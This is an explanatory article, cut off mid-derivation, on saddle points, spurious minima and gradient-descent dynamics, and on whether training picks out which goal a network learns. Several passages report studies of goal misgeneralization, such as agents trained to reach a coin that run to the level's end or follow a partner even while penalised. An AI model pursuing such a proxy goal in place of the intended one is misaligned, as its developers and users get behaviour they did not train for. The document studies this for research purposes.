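# Saddle points, local minima and whether training dynamics select what a neural network learns to pursue

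## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is a search for values that make the function do well at a task. Large networks have so many parameters that very different settings can do equally well on everything in training and still behave differently elsewhere. Theorists of machine learning study the loss function, which training minimises, including its saddle points and many minima. Researchers in AI safety study which goals trained systems act on outside the training environment. Both subjects bear on the question here, which is whether the course of training selects what a network learns to pursue and, if so, how.

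In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video game agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the reward did not distinguish between them. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system rewarded for the intended goal competently pursues a proxy in new situations. A proxy is a cue or goal that agrees with the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere.

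### Loss, gradients and critical points

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, such as the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the right answers. It is a function L(θ) of all the parameters θ. Its gradient ∇L is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against it: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so each step takes less computation and is slightly random. Theorists often work instead with gradient flow, the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow a smooth curve. An agent that learns from reward can be trained in the same way, because the algorithm turns its recorded actions and rewards into a surrogate loss, but the agent's behaviour then changes the data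 it learns from.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a critical point, the loss bends upwards along a direction with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. A local minimum is a point where the loss is no higher than at neighbouring points. It is spurious if its loss is higher than the best achievable loss, and gradient descent could settle there permanently. A saddle point is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as height does at a mountain pass. It is strict if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, in which case the curvature is enough to identify a direction that lowers the loss.

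A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways. A two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). The minima of overparameterised networks usually form curves and surfaces rather than isolated points. Along these curves and surfaces, the loss is constant and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

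### An example with two weights

The simplest network with a saddle multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that it computes abx from x. With one training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that, from suitable starting weights, learning in a much larger network without nonlinear units splits into independent copies of this problem. Results about this small problem therefore also apply to those larger networks.

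The slopes are (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. Both vanish only at the origin and where ab = 1. The loss is zero on the curve ab = 1, a hyperbola with two branches, so every point on it is a global minimum. At the origin the loss is ½, and the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −1 off it. Its eigenvalues are −1, along the line b = a, and +1, along the line b = −a, so the origin is a strict saddle and the loss has no spurious local minimum. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same result when a chain of matrices replaces the two numbers and no layer is narrower than the output. Every local minimum is then global, and every other critical point is a saddle.

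Where does training end? Under gradient flow a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so the difference a² − b² stays constant. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*, point out that the weights therefore follow fixed hyperbolas and cannot explore the plane freely. The start determines the end. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the formula for positive starting weights. With h for the starting value of a² − b², the flow ends at

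a = √((h + √(h² + 4)) / 2), b = 1/a.

A start at (2, 0) has h = 4. Its first movement raises b, which brings it into the region where the formula holds, and it ends near (2.06, 0.49). A few other starts give an idea of the range:

| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.49) | 0.01 | close to (1, 1) | 1 |
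| (0.49, −0.5) | −0.01 | close to (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0, 0), the saddle | 0 |

The last start lies on the line b = −a. There both weights shrink toward zero, and the flow approaches the saddle but takes infinite time to reach it. No other starts lead to the saddle, because the flow conserves a² − b², which is zero at the origin. That leaves only the lines b = −a and b = a, and along b = a the flow moves away from the origin. A line has no area, so a start drawn at random from the plane misses it with probability one. Trajectories that start close to the line b = −a slow down near the saddle, then move to one of the two branches of minima, depending on which side of the line they started on.

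Real training takes finite steps, so the conservation is only approximate. In this example, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², so a first step from (2, 0) with η = 0.1 reduces it by one per cent. In a more realistic test, Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the corresponding quantities in a small six-layer language model trained on Shakespeare with plain SGD for 20,000 updates. Many of these quantities drifted less than comparable ones that have no theoretical reason to stay constant. In two of the layers, however, this held for one group of weights only during the first 5,000 updates. They switched off weight decay, dropout and gradient clipping, all common in practice, to avoid disturbing the effect.

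### Equal loss, with and without equal behaviour

In this example, the path determines which minimum training reaches, but the network behaves the same at all of them. Every point with ab = 1 computes the same function, so (2.06, 0.49) and (1, 1) give identical outputs on every input. They differ in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is about 4.5 at the first point and 2 at the second.

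Nguyen and Montúfar distinguish parameter changes that preserve the function from those that preserve only the loss. A change that preserves the function also preserves the loss, but the converse is generally false. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from a case where the converse fails, in which two parameter settings both score well on the training data but give different outputs on the test data.

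Suppose that another model, with two weights u and v, scores possible moves by adding two terms: cu if the move leads right, and v if it leads towards the coin. Here c is the size of the number the programmer happened to use to encode "right". In training every good move does both and should score 1, so the loss is ½(cu + v − 1)². The minima again form a line, cu + v = 1, but this time they give some moves different scores. A move that leads right and away from the coin scores cu, which is 1 at one minimum (pure "go right"), 0 at another (pure "go to the coin"), and can take any other value elsewhere on the line. Only differences of this sort, in what the network computes, can bear on what it pursues. This loss is a trough with no saddle, and a proof that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum would not settle whether the program learns to go right or to go to the coin.

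### What it means to have learned an objective

The learned objective of a system is the aim that best predicts what the system does where training did not determine its behaviour. The network need not represent this aim internally. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, counting behaviour in some setting as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals are usually consistent with behaviour in training, and behaviour in new situations rules some of them out.

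Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal version. They compare how probable the observed actions are under a mixture of reward-seeking agents and under a mixture of fixed policies, which they call devices. If the agents explain the actions better but the intended reward is low, the goal has misgeneralized. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each reward the system might be pursuing, and this distribution can stay broad. For example, running to the right also fits the aim "run to the tall wall", so they had to test that aim separately. Even in principle, as Levine notes, behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world, because many combinations of the two produce the same actions.

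People say that a network "learned" something and may mean any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a classifier uses a certain rule. If it sorts pictures by colour when its designers wanted it to use shape, its output depends only on colour, and an experimenter can show this by testing it on pictures that vary the two independently.

Saying that an agent pursues a goal is a stronger claim, because the agent must keep choosing actions that bring about some outcome, over many steps and in changed surroundings. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view is turned upside down, the agent gets stuck and simply fails. When its partner visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still follows skilfully, even though it is penalised repeatedly.

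The strongest claim is that the network explicitly represents its goal, meaning that something inside it encodes the target and guides the choice of action. Good behaviour cannot establish this, because a policy that runs right and jumps over whatever is in the way may contain no such representation. Finding an internal signal that correlates with the target is not enough either. Levine describes the further step, which is to overwrite the signal with its value from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes. Most of the experiments on shortcuts support the first claim and some support the second, but neither result establishes the third.

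### What could do the selecting

The scoring program is simple enough to show each of the candidates at work.

The data or the reward come first, because they can remove the ambiguity altogether. If even one training example shows a move that leads right, away from the coin, and gives that move a target score of 0, then u must be 0 and v must be 1.

Architecture and encoding determine which functions are available and how easily training reaches them. A program that receives no information about direction cannot learn "go right". If it receives direction as an input scaled by c, and both weights start at zero, gradient flow ends with a score of c²/(c² + 1) for a move that only leads right. The score is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 3, so a change of units turns an even split into nearly pure "go right".

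Initialisation means the starting values of the weights, which are usually random. With c = 1, the flow keeps u − v constant, so starting at u = 0.6, v = 0 leads to a score of 0.8, while starting at u = v = 0 leads to 0.5.

The optimiser also matters. With c = 3 and weights starting from zero, gradient descent gives a score of 0.9 to a move that only leads right. A rule that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its slope, gives that move 0.75 on the same data and with the same final loss.

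How much each candidate matters depends on details that seem minor. Levine considers a one-dimensional coin game in which a model learns to imitate optimal play under the logistic loss, which never reaches zero and so keeps the weights growing. He reports a theorem that, for linear policies, the encoding rather than the initialisation determines what the model learns. In the squared-loss example above, by contrast, the initialisation has a permanent effect. He lists the question as open for nonlinear networks of finite width, even at a width of two.

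Three terms distinguish these influences. Implicit bias is an optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others of equal loss, even though no term in the loss favours them; the gap between 0.9 and 0.75 is a small example. Inductive bias is the tendency of the whole training set-up (architecture, data encoding, initialisation and optimiser together) to favour some solutions over others. Usage varies, and *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also includes the order of the training data, regularisation and how the finished model is run. Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the course of training, including chance, and not only on data and architecture. Runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise, and AISI lists this as an open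 problem.

A strong inductive bias does not require path dependence. If every run ends in "go right", whatever its random start, then the set-up as a whole is biased towards that solution and the route taken during training does not affect the outcome. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, which suggests that this is the case for the coin, but agreement between seeds does not show whether the architecture, the encoding or the optimiser is responsible.

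## Theory: which saddle points and local minima exist

The critical points of the loss limit where training can end. If many of them were spurious local minima, the random starting weights could decide whether a network learned its task at all. Small networks trained unreliably in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) that this drew researchers towards methods with convex losses, which have no spurious minima. Larger networks later reached very similar performance from different starting weights. One explanation begins with random functions of many variables.

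### Random functions

The simplest argument that most critical points are saddles uses the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues. A critical point of a function of n variables is a local minimum if all n eigenvalues are positive. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, this would happen with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100, so almost every critical point would be a saddle for large n.

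The eigenvalues of a random matrix, however, repel one another and spread out in a semicircular distribution around zero, so their signs are not independent like coin flips. For all of them to be positive, the whole distribution must be pushed to one side of zero. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that for a large symmetric matrix of random real numbers, the probability of this falls as exp(−0.275n²). For n = 100, that is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³. If Hessians were matrices of this kind, random functions would have almost no minima.

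Gaussian random fields on high-dimensional spaces do have minima, because their curvature depends on height. These fields are random smooth functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) shows this by calculating the average number of critical points at each height and index, where the index is the number of negative eigenvalues, or descending directions.

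The eigenvalues at a critical point again form a semicircle, but its centre moves to the right as the height falls. If the centre is at m and the radius is R, the fraction of descending directions is

α = (2/π) ∫ √(1 − y²) dy, with y running from m/R to 1.

If the Hessian's eigenvalues follow a semicircle distribution with centre m and radius R, half the directions descend when m = 0, about a fifth when m = R/2, and none once m reaches R. The fraction of descending directions, α, is nearly the same for nearly all critical points at a given height, and it rises with height. Below a threshold height, almost every critical point is a minimum.

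Moving the whole semicircle is also far more probable than squeezing it. In Bray and Dean's formulas, the number of critical points with centre m is exp(−nm²/R²) times the number with centre zero. Minima are therefore outnumbered by a factor of about eⁿ, or 10⁴³ for n = 100. The coin-flip estimate is closer to this than the plain random matrix estimate is, but it gives the same probability at every height, although minima are very rare at great heights and make up most critical points at low ones.

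Azaïs and Delmas (2025) proved in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* that the layers (only minima at the bottom, then minima mixed with saddles of index 1, and so on) appear only if the region considered is large enough. In smaller regions, the average number of critical points of any fixed index either shrinks exponentially with dimension or follows a pattern that does not depend on the index. In large regions, most minima lie near a height that does not depend on the region's size. The lowest point of the field gets lower as the region grows, so a typical local minimum may be much higher than the best one.

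### From random functions to networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that neural network losses behave like the random fields Bray and Dean studied. They read Bray and Dean as showing that almost all critical points with high loss are saddles, and that local minima have a loss very close to that of the global minimum. If so, training that seems stuck in a poor local minimum is usually crossing the plateau around a saddle. The claim about minima is stronger than the random-field result supports for large regions, but they could test the link between loss and index.

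They used Newton's method to find critical points. It divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. If v is the distance from a critical point along an eigenvector, gradient descent moves by −ηλv, which leads away from the point when λ is negative. Newton's method moves by −v whatever the sign of λ, so it approaches saddles as readily as minima. This makes it useful for finding critical points, although it is a poor way to train.

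They ran 200 searches on a small network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Half of the searches started near points that the network had passed through in 20 training runs, and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained 100 three-layer networks for different lengths of time and searched from there. In both cases, the critical points lay close to a curve along which the fraction of negative eigenvalues rose with the loss. The eigenvalues did not follow a semicircle exactly, and a large share of them lay near zero, which the random-field theory does not predict for critical points at low loss.

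This supports the predicted relation between loss and index in small networks, but the critical points found may not be a representative sample, because the starting points affect what a search finds. Bray and Dean had met the same problem. Their theory predicts that, near the threshold, α grows as the 3/2 power of the height above it, but simulations of glasses had found linear growth. They suggested that the way physicists prepared the simulated glass might have biased the sample. Later work also questioned whether numerical searches in networks reach true critical points.

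Dauphin and colleagues then changed Newton's method so that saddles repel it. Their saddle-free Newton method divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by |λ| instead of λ, so it steps as far as Newton's method but in the direction of gradient descent. Along a direction with λ = −0.01, gradient descent with η = 0.1 increases the distance from the saddle by 0.1 per cent per step, while the new method doubles it. For large networks, where the full Hessian is impractical, they applied the method within a subspace of 500 directions. When they trained a network with seven hidden layers to compress and reconstruct MNIST digits, SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

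A saddle would explain the stall, but so would a long, gently sloping valley. The method speeds up movement along all directions of weak curvature, including those that curve upwards, so its success does not show which of the two caused the stall.

### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the comparison with random fields, which had been an analogy backed by measurements, from the structure of a network. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it if every ReLU on the path has a positive input, and zero otherwise. With H layers of weights, the output is a polynomial of degree H in the weights, whose terms switch on and off with the ReLUs.

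Physicists study a similar polynomial as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet with irregular interactions. Its coefficients are independent random numbers, and its variables lie on a sphere. Mathematicians had already counted its critical points. To turn the network's loss into this energy, Choromanska and colleagues made several assumptions:

| Assumption in the model | Situation in a network |
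|---|---|
| Each path has its own independent, normally distributed input | One input value feeds many paths |
| Each path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs | The inputs and weights determine which ReLUs are on |
| A much smaller set of distinct weights can reproduce the network | Experiments suggest that many weights are redundant |
| The distinct weights are spread evenly over all products of H weights | Each path takes exactly one weight from each layer |
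| The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | The sum usually changes during training |

They say the connection rests on "possibly unrealistic assumptions". They assume independent inputs because no theory existed with or without the dependence. They offer empirical support for redundancy, including a network that lost less than 2.5 per cent in accuracy when its weights were limited to three values.

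Under these assumptions, the spin-glass results apply directly. Let Λ be the number of variables in the polynomial. For large Λ, all critical points with a fixed number of descending directions lie in a band of losses just above the global minimum, and critical points above the band are almost all saddles with many descending directions. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one descending direction, and so on. Solving the spin-glass equations for H = 3 puts the band between −1.657Λ and −1.633Λ, so every local minimum is within about 1.5 per cent of the best value, measured from the average of the random polynomial. For H = 10 the figure is about 11 per cent, so even in the model the quality of the minima depends on depth.

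In the model, averaging over independent switches replaces the ReLUs with a constant factor, so the output no longer has the nonlinearity that lets a network treat different inputs differently. The labels also drop out of both losses considered, absorbed into a constant in one and vanishing in the other. Because the resulting landscape does not depend on how labels relate to inputs, we cannot use it to determine which rule a network learns from the labels.

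Experiments gave this picture some independent support. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on shrunken MNIST digits, each with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. Small networks often ended with high losses, and the spread of losses narrowed as the hidden layer grew, even after rescaling. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian where training ended and found that either none or only around one per cent of its eigenvalues were negative.

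Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked other theorists to remove some of the assumptions used to link neural networks to spin glasses. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed the restriction to ReLUs but still described the assumptions behind the original link as very strong. According to the survey in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has mostly stopped deriving explicit links and instead uses spin glasses to test how gradient descent behaves in many dimensions.

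### Linear networks

The first exact results, which do not assume a random loss landscape, were for linear networks. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared loss of a linear network with one hidden layer is a global minimum. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues note in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014) that this result assumes fewer hidden units than inputs, so the network has to compress its data.

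Suppose a linear network must reproduce two independent inputs, with variances 9 and 1, through a single hidden unit. If the loss is half the squared error, critical points occur at only three loss values: 5, where the network outputs zero; 4.5, where the hidden unit carries only the weaker input; and 0.5, where it carries only the stronger one. The lowest value is the global minimum. The other two critical points are saddles, because some small change to the weights lowers the loss. At 4.5, for example, shifting the hidden unit's weights slightly towards the stronger input lowers it.

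Kawaguchi extended the result in 2016 to linear networks of any depth. Depth does change the saddles, however. With one hidden layer they are all strict. With three or more layers of weights, some have no negative eigenvalue at all. The earlier example with two weights becomes

L(a, b, c) = ½(abc − 1)²

when a third weight joins the product. At the origin every second derivative is now zero, so the Hessian gives no hint of a way down. Yet along the line a = b = c = t the loss is ½(t³ − 1)², which falls for positive t and rises for negative t. The slope near the origin shrinks with the square of the distance instead of in proportion to it, so gradient descent takes longer to leave.

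### Networks with ReLUs

A single ReLU is enough to create spurious local minima. If the two-weight network computes b·max(0, ax), again with input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(b·max(0, a) − 1)². When a is negative, the output is 0 and the loss is ½ for every b. Each of these points is a local minimum because no nearby point has a lower loss, and it is spurious because a = b = 1 gives zero loss. The gradient at these points is zero, so gradient descent cannot leave them, and practitioners call a unit in this state dead.

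Spurious minima also occur when every neuron is on. One example has three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLUs fit them exactly, since max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|. But if each neuron has a bias (an added constant) large enough to keep it on at all three inputs, small changes to the weights leave every neuron on. Nearby settings can then compute only linear functions of the input. The best linear fit is the constant 2/3, with a loss of 1/3, so any such setting that outputs 2/3 is a spurious local minimum. The argument holds for any number of neurons.

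Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved a general version in 2019. They showed that one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU-like units have spurious local minima for almost any realistic dataset that a linear function cannot fit exactly. The loss at these minima equals that of the best linear fit. They also constructed a dataset for which networks with smooth nonlinearities have a bad local minimum. Even a slight nonlinearity can therefore break the guarantee for linear networks.

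Training can reach such minima. Safran and Shamir (2018) studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate a teacher network of the same form on normally distributed inputs, a favourable setting because the learner can represent the right answer. They proved, with computer assistance, that spurious local minima exist for networks of 6 to 20 neurons. In their experiments gradient descent frequently ended in these minima, more often in larger networks. Choromanska and colleagues had seen larger networks do better, but they kept the task fixed, whereas in Safran and Shamir's main experiments the teacher grew along with the learner, leaving the learner no spare neurons. Failures became much rarer when the learner had a few extra neurons.

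### What extra width removes

We can use the one-neuron example to calculate how much spare neurons help. If the starting weights (a, b) are small and point in a random direction, half of all starts have a negative a and never move. Another eighth have a positive a but a b below −a. Gradient flow then lowers a to zero before b can become positive, and the neuron dies. A single neuron therefore fails from five eighths of starts. If a network adds the outputs of m such neurons, it needs only one good start among them to reach zero loss, so it fails with probability (5/8)ᵐ. This probability is 62.5 per cent for one neuron, 0.9 per cent for ten and less than one in ten billion for fifty.

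A network of fifty dead neurons is still a spurious local minimum, although random starts almost never lead to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in a review of theorems about these landscapes, likewise report that wide networks can have suboptimal local minima under certain assumptions. Some of the theorems do show that wide networks have no "bad basins", roughly regions of poor solutions that one can leave only by increasing the loss.

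Gradient descent can get stuck even where there is no bad basin, as with a dead neuron at a = −1 and b = −1. Raising b to 1 leaves the loss at ½, and then raising a to 1 brings it to zero without ever increasing it. Gradient descent does not take this path because the gradient at the start is zero.

ReLUs also complicate the definition of a critical point, since the loss has kinks where a neuron switches on or off. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) therefore calls a point stationary if the loss has no downward slope in any direction. It then classifies the stationary points of networks with one hidden layer using what it calls escape neurons. In a network with a single output, an escape neuron has an output weight of zero, and turning its input weights in some direction would make its activity correlate with the remaining error. Turning them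 slightly and then adjusting the output weight lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the change, much as at a strict saddle. A stationary point with no escape neurons is always a local minimum. A stationary point with escape neurons is never a local minimum if the network has one output, but it may be if the network has several.

One of their experiments ended in a spurious local minimum even though the network had many more neurons than it needed to fit the data. They trained 50 ReLU neurons, with 150 weights in total, on five data points with one-dimensional inputs, starting from weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss stalled and dropped twice, after about 42,000 and 152,000 epochs, and then stalled permanently at a point without escape neurons. Fifty neurons can fit any five targets exactly, but the working neurons had aligned in two groups while their weights were still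 tiny, and each group then acted as a single neuron. One group's kink lay at the last training input, so the learned function had only one bend between the first input and the last. The targets fall, rise and fall again, which a function with one bend cannot match. The small starting weights contributed heavily to this outcome.

Adding neurons to a network that is already stuck at a local minimum may not let it escape either, and the outcome depends partly on how they are added. Wu and colleagues consider replacing a neuron with several copies that point in the same direction and together contribute what the original did. If the original network was at a local minimum without escape neurons and every copy has a positive share of the contribution, the wider network is also at a local minimum. If a copy has a zero or negative share, this can create a path along which the loss decreases.

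### What "local minima are not a problem" can mean

For linear networks, the phrase can mean that no spurious minima exist, which is a theorem. For ReLU networks, it has to mean that training from ordinary starting weights rarely ends at a poor minimum when the network has more neurons than it needs. Counting critical points cannot establish this, because the number of minima of a given kind doesn't determine how many starting points lead to them. The figure of five eighths for a single ReLU came from following the gradient flow, not from counting minima.

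People also use the phrase to mean that the minima which training reaches are equally good. Choromanska and colleagues found that the losses of their larger networks clustered tightly, which supports this claim in one respect. But the correlation between training loss and test loss across runs fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. They conclude that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of limited use. The weaker correlation also means that, in the larger networks, training loss is a weaker guide to how solutions will differ on new data. Two networks with similar test losses may also compute different functions, because they may make their errors on different images.

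Developers can detect a spurious minimum from its high training loss and restart with new weights. But a network can reach zero training loss without learning the intended goal, as the scoring program in the coin example does at the minimum where it simply goes right.

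## Theory: how gradient descent passes saddle points, and how that orders learning

Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because the gradient there is small. Whether saddles hinder training depends on how long it takes to get past them. The delay can differ between parts of a task, so saddles also affect the order in which a network learns and, in some cases, which rule it learns.

### Leaving a strict saddle

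Suppose the Hessian at a saddle has a negative eigenvalue −λ, and let x be the distance from the saddle along the corresponding direction. Apart from a constant, the loss along this direction is roughly −½λx², so its slope is −λx, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 + ηλ. With η = λ = 0.1, this factor is 1.01, and x grows from 0.000001 to 1 in about 1,390 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only about 690 steps. In this approximation, gradient descent fails to escape along this direction only if x starts at exactly zero.

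Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved a general version in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*. They assume that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, that its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved, and that the step size is below 1/ℓ. Under these assumptions, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle has zero volume, so a random start from any continuous distribution avoids it with probability one. Near the saddle, these points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, which therefore has zero volume. Steps this small make each update invertible, so the set of starting points that lead to the surface also has zero volume. In the two-weight example, the surface is the line b = −a. Panageas and Piliouras later extended the theorem to saddles that form continuous families, as they usually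 do in networks.

The theorem does not cover non-strict saddles, which can attract many starting points. The loss x³/3 + y²/2 has such a saddle at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 1. The loss is lower at negative x, but gradient flow that starts at positive x slows down as x approaches zero and never crosses it, so half of all starting points lead to the saddle.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long an escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) constructs smooth functions on which gradient descent passes a series of strict saddles. From ordinary random starts, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The delays build up because, while gradient descent leaves one saddle, it shrinks the coordinate along which it must leave the next. If that coordinate shrinks twice as fast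 as escaping coordinates grow, and the first escape takes T steps, then the second takes about 2T more. Each further saddle triples the total, so passing ten saddles takes nearly 20,000T steps.

A little noise prevents this. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed gradient descent that makes a small random jump when the gradient is small. They assume limits on how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change, with ρ as the limit for the Hessian. With high probability, the method then finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). The number of steps grows as 1/ε² and depends on the dimension only through powers of its logarithm. In the example with η = λ = 0.1, a jump of 0.000001 along the descending direction would limit the delay at each saddle to about 1,390 steps, however many saddles came before. But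 a point whose lowest curvature is zero can also meet these conditions, so the method can satisfy the guarantee by finding a non-strict saddle.

### Flatter saddles in deeper networks

Depth produces non-strict saddles, as the three-weight example showed. In a chain of r equal weights w with target 1, gradient flow near the origin follows dw/dt ≈ wʳ⁻¹. For r = 2 this is exponential growth. For larger r, the growth starts much more slowly. This equation gives the following times for w to grow from a small starting value ε to 0.5:

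| Number of small weights r | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same pattern holds in fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh. They consider gradient flow on the squared loss, with a single output, and start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the others at an ordinary scale. The time to the first escape is then proportional to

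1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and ε^−(r−2)/Γ for r ≥ 3.

Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the input multiplied by the target, so a stronger linear correlation between input and target shortens the delay. Total depth, width and nonlinearity change only the constant factor. A ten-layer network with two small layers therefore escapes in logarithmic time, like a two-layer network.

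The proof extends the conservation law for linear networks, under which the difference in size between adjacent layers stays constant. With a nonlinearity σ, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh, this expression is of order z³, so the change is negligible while the signals z inside the network are small. The layers therefore grow nearly in step, and the whole escape from the saddle point reduces to the growth of one signal.

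Rawal and DeWeese tested the law by fitting the unknown constant at one starting scale for each r and predicting the escape times at other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the results, and they also held for inputs from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for gradient descent and SGD with finite steps. The law applies only when Γ is positive. If the target consists of several features whose linear correlations cancel, Γ is zero and any escape happens on a different timescale.

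The theory covers only the first escape, which in this setting does not put features in any order. With a single output, the network grows along one input direction, and its correlations with all the features in the target rise together. The ratios between these correlations depend only on the input covariance and the target, not on the random starting weights.

### When training never gets past

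Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network can stop permanently at a poor solution. Their proof covers certain sets of three data points, such as inputs of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLUs with biases can fit these points exactly. But if the starting weights are small enough and each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the length of its input weight vector, gradient flow ends with the outputs of the best straight-line fit, which for this example is the constant 0.7. How small the weights must be does not depend on the network's width, so the result holds for any number of neurons, even infinitely many.

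The cause lies early in training, when all the weights are tiny and the network outputs almost nothing. Every neuron therefore receives the same error signal, which is the targets themselves. A neuron's input weights rotate much faster than they grow. All neurons with positive output weights turn towards the average of the inputs, with each input weighted by its target, except those that are inactive at all three inputs and never move. In the example, this average points along the bias alone, so the aligned neurons are active at all three inputs. Neurons with negative output weights stay close to zero. The aligned neurons then grow together like a single neuron, which acts linearly on these points. By then, no active neuron points in a direction that could add the missing bend.

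In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation on similar data, the neurons had aligned after about 3,000 iterations, but the network was still at the straight-line fit after two million. The run by Wu and colleagues in which 50 neurons failed to fit five points stalled in a similar way.

The relative sizes of the starting weights determine what kind of point training ends at. If each output weight starts exactly as large as the neuron's input weights, the end point can be a saddle. Lee and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because ReLUs put kinks in the loss. If the output weights start strictly larger, the end point is a local minimum. Without either restriction, some output weights change sign early, and training on these three points reaches zero loss. Earlier theorems that guarantee success for infinitely wide networks assume either a smooth nonlinearity or unlimited data. Those assumptions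 turn out to matter, though they looked like technical conditions. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures whenever a dataset has many points in few dimensions, but they proved only the three-point case.

### Why stronger correlations come first

Saddles make linear networks with one hidden layer and several outputs learn in a definite order. Saxe and colleagues split such a network into copies of the two-weight problem, each with its own target s, which measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs predicts one pattern in the outputs. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, s is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.

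With s as the target instead of 1, gradient flow changes a at the rate (s − ab)b and b at the rate (s − ab)a. Writing p = ab for the strength learned so far, the product rule gives dp/dt = (s − p)(a² + b²). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2p. With a constant τ to set the unit of time,

τ dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

The right-hand side is close to zero both when the network has learned almost nothing and when it has almost finished. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

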